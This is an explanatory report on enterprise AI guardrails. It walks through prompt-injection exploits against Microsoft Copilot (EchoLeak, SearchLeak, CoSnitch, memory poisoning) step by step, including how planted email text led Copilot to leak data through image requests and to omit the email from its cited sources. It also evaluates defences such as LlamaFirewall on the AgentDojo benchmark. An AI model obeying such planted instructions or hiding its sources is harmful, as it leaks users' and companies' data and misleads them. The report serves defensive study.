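# Prompt injection, leaks of personal and health data, and unverified automated actions as targets of enterprise AI guardrails

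## What guardrails are and the four risks they are meant to reduce

An AI guardrail is any control that a company places around a language model to limit what the model reads, says or does. Examples include a program that scans incoming email for suspicious text, a rule that caps payments, and a manager who has to approve a payment before it goes out. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer from the software vendor IBM, also counts company policies and monitoring as guardrails. Companies use guardrails to reduce four risks: instructions that outsiders plant in the text a model reads, exposure of personal and health data, biased decisions, and harmful actions that nobody checked.

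All four risks grow more serious once a company connects a model to its mailboxes, databases and payment systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas the same error in a system with access to a bank account can become a payment that is hard to reverse.

### An assistant that issues refunds

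For example, a retailer might use an AI assistant to handle complaints. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The assistant reads the email, looks up the order, refunds $40 and sends a reply.

The language model does only a small part of this. It takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it cannot open a mailbox or move money. Ordinary software does that, in a loop. The software first combines the retailer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's email into one text. The model continues this text with a request for the order record, and the software queries the database and adds the result. The model continues the longer text with a request for a $40 refund, the payment system pays it, and the software adds the confirmation. The model then produces a reply to the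 customer, which the software sends.

Each of those requests is a tool call, which is model output that software carries out. The context is all the text available to the model at one moment, and it grows with every turn of the loop. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) lists its contents as instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, memory from earlier sessions and input from people the company has no reason to trust.

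An agent is a language model together with the tools that let it read data and take actions over several steps. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, told the US standards agency NIST that the term has no settled definition yet, but the official and academic definitions are similar. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a generative model and the software that equips it with tools. Syed and colleagues add the condition that people check on the agent far less often than it acts. The retailer saves labour because nobody reviews each refund before it goes out, but that also means nobody is there to stop a wrong one.

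### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

The retailer's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as parts of one sequence of tokens. Developers add labels that show which text came from the company, which from a user and which from a tool. These labels influence the model, but nothing in it forces it to obey text under one label and treat text under another only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds more than from its label. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to the way models predict each token from the ones before it, a process that does not distinguish instructions from data.

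Security engineers can prevent a similar attack on databases, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written web page builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types database commands where a name belongs can get the database to run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by giving the database a command with a gap in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database then treats the text only as a value, even if it contains commands.

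Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wanted the same arrangement for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C thinks there is a good chance that no equivalent fix will ever come. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the technology does not have built in. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out.

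David C therefore prefers a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. The refund assistant fits this description because it can issue refunds, the customer cannot, and the customer's words go straight into its context. Older kinds of confused deputy can be fixed, but on this view a language model will remain open to such tricks, so the company has to plan for the times when one succeeds. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests, the task may be a poor one for a language model. The prediction that the weakness cannot be fixed could be wrong, but the design advice would still hold because it is based on how the models work now.

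### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is direct when the person using the model types the text, as when an employee of the retailer tries to get the assistant to show a record the employee has no right to see. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads during a task, such as a customer's email, a web page or an attachment.

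Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, and Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining it four months earlier. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named the indirect form and observed that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompts.

The indirect form matters more for agents. The attacker doesn't need an account with the retailer or a password, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it, and the staff who use the assistant may never see that text. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. Each additional tool increases the exposure to attack, as Anthropic notes, and a task with several steps gives an attacker several chances. To settle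 one complaint, the refund assistant might read the email, the free-text notes in the customer's record and a courier's tracking page, and different outsiders can write to each of them.

### Which of the four risks need an attacker

Planted instructions require an attacker almost by definition, since somebody has to write the text, almost always with a purpose. They also differ from the other risks on the list because they do no damage until the agent acts on them, and the damage is then a leak, a skewed decision or a harmful action. All three can happen without any injection, so a retailer that blocked every planted instruction would still face most of the risks on the list.

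Data can be exposed with or without an attacker. This section refers to two legal categories of data, personally identifiable information (PII) and protected health information (PHI). NIST's *personal data* glossary entry defines PII as information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or combined with other information linked to that person. The University of Oregon's *Protected Health Information* page describes PHI as identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care that is held by an organisation covered by the US health privacy law HIPAA, or by that organisation's contractor. Because the category depends on who holds the information as well as on its content, a customer's remark about her diabetes is PII in an ordinary shop's inbox but PHI in a clinic's.

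Security specialists use the term exfiltration when an attacker gets such data out of the company. But an agent can also expose data during normal work. Syed and colleagues list failures such as an agent sending personal details to an outside search service and an agent bringing up a previous user's health data in a new session. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read.

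Biased decisions can also occur without an attacker, although someone who tampers with a model's training data can cause them deliberately. The refund assistant might, for example, reject complaints written in clumsy English more often than those in fluent English. Each refusal may come with a plausible reason, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions.

The last risk, a harmful action that nobody checked, is the hardest for older approaches to security to handle. In Anthropic's example, a user tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and everything a particular person sent. The user meant only emails that met both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. No one broke in, the agent had permission to delete mail, and it was pursuing the user's goal as it interpreted it. Anthropic argues that NIST's existing frameworks have no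 category for this because they address outside adversaries and people who misuse the system on purpose. NIST's request had already partly addressed this gap by listing the behaviour of uncompromised models as a separate risk, alongside attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. But the request still describes the harm as a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a mistaken refund does not fit easily into any of these categories.

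### Where a control can sit

Follow the customer's email through the retailer's system and there are five places to put a control.

The first place for a guardrail is in front of the model. A filter is a guardrail that inspects text and blocks, edits or flags it. Here it can look for planted instructions before the email enters the context. It can also redact the email, which means finding identifying details and removing or replacing them, so that the model never receives the customer's card number. Software can also mark the email as data, which makes an injection less likely to succeed. David C is wary of filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

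The model's training comes next. A developer can train a model to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in retrieved text, or to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous. The retailer chooses a model but has little control over how it is trained.

A second filter can check the reply before it reaches the customer. Krantz and Jonker describe classifiers that check text sentence by sentence and either block a sensitive passage or replace it with a notice. This catches another customer's address in a reply, however it got there.

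An action check is a test that a tool call must pass before it runs. Ordinary code can confirm that a refund does not exceed the price of the order and goes back to the card used for the purchase. A second model can compare the call with company policy, and a person can decide on large refunds. In their 2026 guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies recommend that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. But Anthropic warns of consent fatigue, in which someone who faces hundreds of approval requests in a session gets into the habit of clicking yes.

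Access rights underlie all of this. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that has to read email need not read all of it, as Anthropic puts it, and one that makes payments need not be able to pay just anyone. David C reports a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes text from that party. Under that rule, the assistant could read a stranger's email only with the privileges the retailer would give a stranger, and it would need a separate, protected step to pay the refund.

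Code that caps a refund and an account that cannot reach other customers' records have an advantage over other guardrails because they work the same way whatever the email contained and however the model responded. Anthropic concludes that a model's surroundings determine the damage from a failure more reliably than the model's own robustness does. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in pointing to the customer's side of the system, but David C, who sells none, also prioritizes safeguards that limit actions over attempts to keep malicious text out.

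Limits on access don't help when the task itself requires the dangerous power. The assistant's job is to pay refunds, so a dishonest $40 claim on a real $40 order passes every check above. Access limits also don't address bias, since an assistant with very narrow access can still refuse one group of customers more often than another. To address bias, ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring an agent's outputs and behaviour over time, which in practice means keeping records of its decisions.

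### How to read the error rates

A filter can flag a harmless item, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the filter flags. Most filters give each item a score and flag those above a threshold, so the company can trade one error for the other by changing the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also stops more harmless mail, as Krantz and Jonker explain.

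Even with a low false positive rate, false alarms can make up most of the review work. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of which carry planted instructions, and its filter misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail. The filter stops nine attacks and about 100 ordinary complaints, so about eleven of every twelve flagged emails are harmless. Someone then has to read the flagged emails or leave those customers without an answer.

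Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. A missed email is not yet a successful attack, because the model may ignore the instruction or an action check may stop the refund. A test with a fixed list of old attacks gives a lower rate than one in which skilled people adapt to the defence. A low rate per attempt also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls and respond to them, because an attacker who is still refining the wording will probably cause some.

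## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot send out company data

In January 2025, security researchers found that a stranger could email an employee and get Microsoft 365 Copilot to send the company's data to an outside server. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their own mail, files and chats. The attack required the employee to keep using Copilot, but not to click on anything.

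The researchers worked at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, and named the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, Aim Labs built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft in January. Microsoft had partly fixed the flaw by April and completed the fix in May with a change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to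 SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

The vulnerability remained open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it. As far as Ravia knows, customers' administrators had no setting that would have closed it.

### How a stranger's email got in among the company's files

Copilot cannot hold a company's whole archive in its context. When an employee asks a question, software searches the employee's mailbox, stored documents, internal websites and Teams chat history, and adds the most relevant passages to the context along with the question. The model then uses the question and passages to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

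Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but an outsider can still get text to it by emailing an employee, because the mailbox is one of the places Copilot searches.

The attacker still needs Copilot's search to retrieve that email. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects, and select the passages closest to the question. Ravia did not know whether Copilot works this way, because Microsoft does not publish the details. If Copilot does work this way, an email about one subject would come up only when somebody asked about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email covering many subjects employees commonly ask about, and in the demonstration Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

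If an employee asks how parental leave works, the search might return the leave policy, a page from a personnel file and the attacker's email, and the model receives them as one text. In Aim Labs' demonstration, the email contained an instruction to find the most sensitive item in the context and put it into a web address. The attacker could get only what was in the context, which included retrieved files, the earlier conversation and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

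Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text makes the model use internal data that the outsider has no right to. The new term is meant to help engineers build a specific defence, as happened when they singled out stack overflows from other memory errors. Willison (2025), commenting on the day of disclosure, saw no need for a new name for the weakness behind all prompt injection. The term would be useful if software could reliably detect when outside text makes a model use internal data. Aim Labs says it has built a guardrail that does this for any AI application, but Ravia gives no test results for it, and Aim Security had a product to sell.

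### The controls between the email and the attacker

Microsoft had put several guardrails in the way, and the attack had to get past all of them.

The email first had to pass an injection classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions and stop them before they reach Copilot's language model. Aim Labs got past it with an email that read like a request from one person to another and never mentioned an AI. Businesses routinely send such requests, which become attacks only when a model acts on them. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real injections to train a classifier on, and concludes that detecting such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible.

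Once the instruction was in the context, the attacker needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, but its answers could contain links. When someone clicks a link, the text of its address reaches the server, which normally records it in a log. If Copilot put a password in a link to the attacker's server and the employee clicked it, the attacker could read the password in the log.

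Microsoft had anticipated this, and its software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before employees saw them. However, the formatting notation that Copilot uses allows more than one way to write a link, and the software covered only the usual one. The same gap existed for images, which made the attack worse because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, without anyone having to click.

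The browser enforced the next limit, a content security policy, in which a website lists the addresses from which its pages may load material. The list for Copilot's page did not include the attacker's server, so the browser would have refused to contact it. But the list included many Microsoft addresses, and one of them led to a Teams service that would fetch content from any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. Aim Labs had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but that route required the employee to accept an invitation.

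A last safeguard was that Copilot normally lists the sources of its answers, so an unfamiliar email among them might have made the employee suspicious. But the planted text included a request to leave the email out, and Copilot omitted it. Reddy and Gujral point out that the employee would have noticed, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft could repair some of these failures more fully than others. The link filter and the list of permitted addresses had ordinary software faults. A formatting notation has fixed rules, so a programmer can make the filter cover every form of link, and an engineer can check each permitted address for services that forward requests. Wording has no such rules, as David C warned, so Microsoft could not be sure that even a better classifier would catch every email like this one.

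Microsoft kept the classifier approach and added other defences. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips the overlooked kinds of link and image from outside content. That July, Microsoft (2025) also listed among its defences detection tools, firmer standing instructions to the model, and "Spotlighting", a technique for marking off untrusted text.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) set out a test for this risk. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that lacks any one of the three is safe from this kind of theft.

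Copilot had all three, although its ability to send data out was easy to miss because it could not send email. Willison counts anything that can trigger a web request as a way to send data out, including an image that loads or a link that someone might click. A company that checked only for obvious sending tools would have judged Copilot safe.

Of the three, Microsoft could not have removed private data altogether and still had a product, since employees use Copilot to search their company's information. Narrower access would have limited how much could leak. Varonis, a data security company, gives the example of a marketing employee whose assistant could leak marketing plans but not financial information. That helps the company as a whole, but the finance director's assistant would still need access to financial information and could leak it.

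Removing untrusted content would have meant keeping outside email away from internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use outside ones only when the user explicitly asks. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts, and they acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. This could be a considerable drawback for employees who deal with outsiders. For example, a salesperson checking whether a customer's latest request fits the company's price list needs an answer that draws on both documents. Outside content is also hard to keep separate, because employees save suppliers' documents in internal folders and forward outside email to each other. Researchers have designed agents that can handle outside text without letting it control their actions,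 but a company has to build these around the task.

Of the steps in the attack, sending the data out was the one Microsoft could have blocked with the least loss to users. An answer about parental leave is just as useful without a picture from an unknown server, and Microsoft was already trying to block such pictures. Users would have lost some outside links and previews. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the data takes out. Reddy and Gujral likewise expect a strict browser policy, or a relay that loads only approved images, to stop a leak that needs no click, but they expect labels on outside text to fail on their own. They base these expectations on the design of the attack and ran no experiments.

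Blocking the routes data could take out of the company still leaves the planted instruction in the context. The instruction might still change an answer, for example by supplying the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the trifecta does not cover that harm because no data leaves the company. Blocking outside access also removes more useful functions as assistants become agents, because an agent that answers customers or looks things up on the web needs that access. The company then has to restrict where the agent can send things and what it can include.

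Willison is also deeply suspicious of guardrail products that promise to catch, for example, 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. The classifier's failure in EchoLeak supports that suspicion. But the browser's limit on outside addresses is also a guardrail, and a tighter list of allowed addresses would have stopped the image request whatever the email contained.

### Was it the first attack of its kind?

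In their title, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. They write that such attacks had been largely theoretical until then, with no confirmed real-world breaches. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used it against a victim.

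Demonstrations before EchoLeak had already shown that planted text could get data out of commercial AI products. Willison commented that the same weakness had already appeared in a dozen products, and his trifecta article lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025. They include flaws in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and a Microsoft Copilot product.

Ravia's narrower claim, that EchoLeak avoided the limitations of earlier attacks, is easier to defend. In those attacks, either the user had to point the assistant at the malicious material or the attacker could extract only very restricted data. Willison does not dispute this and describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of the older attacks. Ravia also calls it the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used, which goes too far given how many working demonstrations came before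 it.

EchoLeak thus advanced a known technique. The victim no longer had to cooperate, except by asking Copilot a question that happened to bring up the email.

### SearchLeak and other later flaws

In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another serious flaw in Copilot that could leak data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), a copy of the advisory on a security firm's website, lists the same score of 9.3, no action required from the victim and no known exploitation. The advisory describes the mechanism only as a form of command injection.

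SearchLeak, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2026, is better documented. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that an employee had to click a link, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that screen for suspicious websites would not have blocked it. The link contained the attacker's text. When the page opened, the text went to Copilot's company search as if the employee had typed it, and Copilot followed it as an instruction. An attacker could have obtained data including security codes in email subject lines, meeting details and internal files.

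One remedy for EchoLeak, keeping outside email apart from internal files, would not have helped here. The attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's own question, so labels marking retrieved material as untrusted would not have applied to them.

The data then left by a familiar route, the browser's request for an image. Microsoft's software made Copilot's output harmless by turning any web code in it into plain text, but only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers while it is still producing them, so the browser had already requested the attacker's image by then. The browser's list of permitted addresses should have blocked that request, but the list included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search fetched pictures from any address it received.

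A Teams service had played the same role in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted addresses that Ravia published in 2025, so checking every entry for services that forward requests could have revealed this route a year earlier. Varonis now recommends that check and advises developers to sanitize a model's output when it is displayed.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical in its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but gave it a score of only 6.5 and noted that the attack required the user to act. The company reported no exploitation and had already fixed the flaw on its servers.

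Two more of Varonis's findings concern Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click theft of personal data. *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) followed in August with another one-click attack, which could read accounts the user had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail and Google Drive. Varonis had reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on August 18. Varonis presents CoSnitch as a danger to companies, but the United Nations University notes that it did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the danger to a company came from employees who connected work accounts to the consumer product.

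CoSnitch is an example of a data leak that is hard to block. The attacker's instruction used Copilot's ability to open and summarise web pages to send data inside a page's address. To network monitoring tools, the request looked like any other page request from Copilot. Microsoft could not remove the feature without taking away something people use every day.

Varonis also found that hidden text on a web page could add an instruction to Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instruction remained, even after password changes, until the user deleted it. In one test, a planted memory made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. That attack does harm without sending data out, so checking for the trifecta would not have revealed it.

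The problem extends beyond Microsoft. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in different ways within ten days that July. The targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and Constantin traced all four attacks to the same underlying flaw.

### Whether criminals use indirect injection

Researchers found all these flaws, and neither Microsoft nor Varonis reported any criminal use of them. For EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the evidence for this comes mainly from Microsoft, which can examine its own servers but also has a reputation to protect. Customers would have had trouble checking for themselves because the EchoLeak attack kept the email out of Copilot's list of sources.

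The best evidence on the prompt injections outsiders plant in web pages comes from a Google study. Google's security staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then used the Gemini model to sort the results and had people check what remained. Most of the initial matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, which shows how false positives can outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare.

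Among the genuine cases, Google found many pranks, such as hidden text to change an assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted to shape AI summaries of their pages, promote their business in AI recommendations, or keep AI agents away. Only a few cases were attempts to steal data, and these looked like experiments. Others contained commands to delete files on a user's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

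Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages behind that figure, so the increase may represent few cases. Its search would have missed unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media.

Other reports from 2026 describe more purposeful attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a separate investigation by the security firm Forcepoint, which also found planted instructions on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, documents a scam page with hidden text meant to get the page past an AI system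 that reviews advertisements. Microsoft described legitimate businesses doing something similar, using "summarize" buttons on their websites to plant instructions that favoured them in the memory of visitors' AI assistants.

A market for indirect injection tools may be forming. Proofpoint, an email security company, found sellers advertising such software on criminal forums, though it considers the software still experimental. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers offer the tools by subscription. The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks.

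Criminals are therefore trying indirect injection on public websites, and so far the clearest cases involve fraud. There is much less evidence about email, the route EchoLeak used, because web archives and criminal forums don't show what arrives in company mailboxes. Microsoft is in a better position to find out. According to Microsoft (2026), its Defender email security service began in July 2026 to quarantine messages it identifies with high confidence as prompt injection, by default on some of the more expensive plans. If Microsoft published how many messages Defender quarantines and how many of those are harmless, companies would have a direct measure of how often attackers try prompt injection by email.

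## LlamaFirewall: filters that look for injected instructions

LlamaFirewall is a set of filters that Meta released in April 2025 to protect AI agents against prompt injection and keep them from producing insecure code. One of its parts does the same job as the classifier that the EchoLeak email got past. Because Meta published the software, other researchers can run it and measure how many attacks it stops and how much ordinary work it blocks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters as a final layer of defence against risks that a model's training does not fully remove, and says that Meta uses them in production.

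### How the three filters work

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent planning a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. The agent browses travel sites and can request booking data from other companies' servers. On one review site, an attacker has hidden an instruction for the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's server.

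The first filter, PromptGuard 2, scores the page before it enters the agent's context. It is a small language model that classifies text instead of continuing it, and Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. The bigger of its two versions has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the models that run agents usually have billions. PromptGuard 2 can process only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one. If a score is above the developer's threshold, LlamaFirewall drops the page.

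Meta's documentation shows where PromptGuard is weak. It assigns this classifier to "universal" attacks, which use stock phrasing that would work on many models. It lists only the second filter for instructions written to fit one agent's job. The EchoLeak email used none of the stock phrasing.

The second filter, AlignmentCheck, is a much larger model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the model as Llama 4 Maverick. It receives the user's request, the agent's tool calls and output, and its chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a task. Summarising a chat history does not help plan a beach trip, so AlignmentCheck should flag it, and LlamaFirewall then stops the agent before the request goes out. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* says this comparison can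 expose instructions that look harmless on their own. Since AlignmentCheck can stop a tool call, it is also an action check. But it still relies on a language model's judgement, and Chennabasappa and colleagues call it experimental.

CodeShield, the third filter, checks code written by agents against rules for known insecure patterns, without running the code. In Meta's example, a developer wants to filter users by email domain, and the agent copies popular online code that would allow SQL injection. Nobody planted the flaw, so PromptGuard has nothing to detect. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent has to rewrite it until it passes.

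The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025), a repost of a MarkTechPost article, reports that 96% of the code CodeShield flagged was insecure (its precision) and that it caught 79% of the insecure code in the test (its recall).

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Meta tested the filters against prompt injection on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications in which an agent works while an attacker tries to redirect it. AgentDojo has four environments: a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office suite with email, calendar and files. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

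Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank environment has 16 tasks and nine goals, which makes 144 test cases, and the four environments together have 629. In each case, the attacker's instruction is in something the agent has to read for the task, such as the bill.

Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts, mailboxes and files to see whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues decided not to use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

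The benchmark reports the attack success rate and two measures of useful work: the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share it completes correctly during one. A filter that stopped the agent whenever it opened a file would have a very low attack success rate but be useless. In the original 2024 experiments, an injection classifier from ProtectAI had a milder version of this problem. Any alarm ended the agent's run, and false positives were so frequent that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

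AgentDojo's scores are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how well they will work in a real company. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a NeurIPS paper, reports that AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks have flawed success measures and bugs that prevent agents from completing some tasks.

### What the filters stopped and what they cost

In Meta's test of agents built on ten different models, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without filters. The Daily Pac reports that PromptGuard alone reduced this to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck alone to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%, a 90% reduction. With both filters, the agents completed 42.7% of their tasks. The Daily Pac calls this a modest drop but does not give the completion rate without filters. It reports minimal loss from PromptGuard alone and gives no completion rate for AlignmentCheck alone.

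*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. Average attack success fell from 15.6% to 1.7%, close to Meta's result, while the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 78 to 75 out of 97. The banking tasks saw the largest drop, from 15 completed out of 16 to 12, although with so few tasks this could partly be chance. The average time per task rose from five seconds to 14, and token use doubled.

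AlignmentCheck did less well on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where attack success fell only from 31% to 14%. Ji and colleagues note that the attacker's tools in that benchmark imitate legitimate ones, which makes the benchmark harder for defences that judge intent. An agent that calls a fake market-data tool still appears to be researching the market, as the user asked.

PromptGuard's results depend even more on the test. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that it caught 97.5% of attacks on a private Meta dataset, with a false positive rate of 1%. On AgentDojo it prevented only a little over half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a test in AgentDojo's simulated bank, with three tasks run twice each, in which PromptGuard prevented no attacks. The planted text reached the agent in four of the six attacked runs, and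 all four ended with a transfer to the attacker, with or without PromptGuard. Six runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result fits the weakness that Meta's documentation describes.

Some other filters block attacks but also keep the agent from completing legitimate tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested several filters on part of AgentDojo. One reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a second filter, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. A filter made of fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of its 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a filter.

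### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Attacks may make up half or more of a benchmark, but they are rare in a company's ordinary documents. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents a day and one in 100,000 contains a planted instruction. Suppose also that the company's filter catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

Ten of the documents are malicious, and the filter catches 9.5 of them on average. The other 999,990 are harmless, and 1% of that is about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

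9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%,

or about one in a thousand. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, the company needs about 21 people working eight hours a day to find nine or ten attacks. At that volume, consent fatigue is likely.

Catching all ten attacks would hardly help, because the filter would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless document in 100,000. AgentDojo has only 97 harmless tasks, too few to measure a rate that low. A company would have to run the filter on several hundred thousand of its own documents and check everything it flagged.

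False alarms are more likely in long documents. If PromptGuard scans a report in 20 segments and each harmless segment has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Segments of the same report are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a rate measured on short texts can still be far too low for long ones.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to set the threshold high, so that the filter blocks only what it scores as almost certainly malicious. Suppose a higher threshold reduced the catch rate to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. The filter would catch six of the ten attacks and raise 100 false alarms, which one person could check in under two hours. But four attacks a day would get through, so the company would need other controls to limit what those attacks could do.

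A second filter can help with false alarms or with missed attacks, depending on how the company combines the two. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks on another private Meta dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Suppose a second filter with those rates makes its errors independently of the first:

| Rule | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 9.5 | 10,000 |
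| Block if either filter objects | 9.9 | 34,700 |
| Block only if both object | 7.9 | 250 |

LlamaFirewall's workflow follows the second rule, since either PromptGuard or AlignmentCheck can stop the agent. This is sensible when a missed attack could empty a bank account, but the third rule would probably be better for an agent that summarises newsletters.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the software does next. Ji and colleagues tested another defence, Task Shield, that had a very high false positive rate, yet the agent completed slightly more tasks with it than without it. When Task Shield flags a possible injection, it adds a prompt that steers the agent back to the user's request instead of stopping the agent. Running the agent with Task Shield took about 60 times as many tokens as running it alone, so false alarms would increase the company's computing costs rather than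 cause it to lose work.

### A filter in production at Uber

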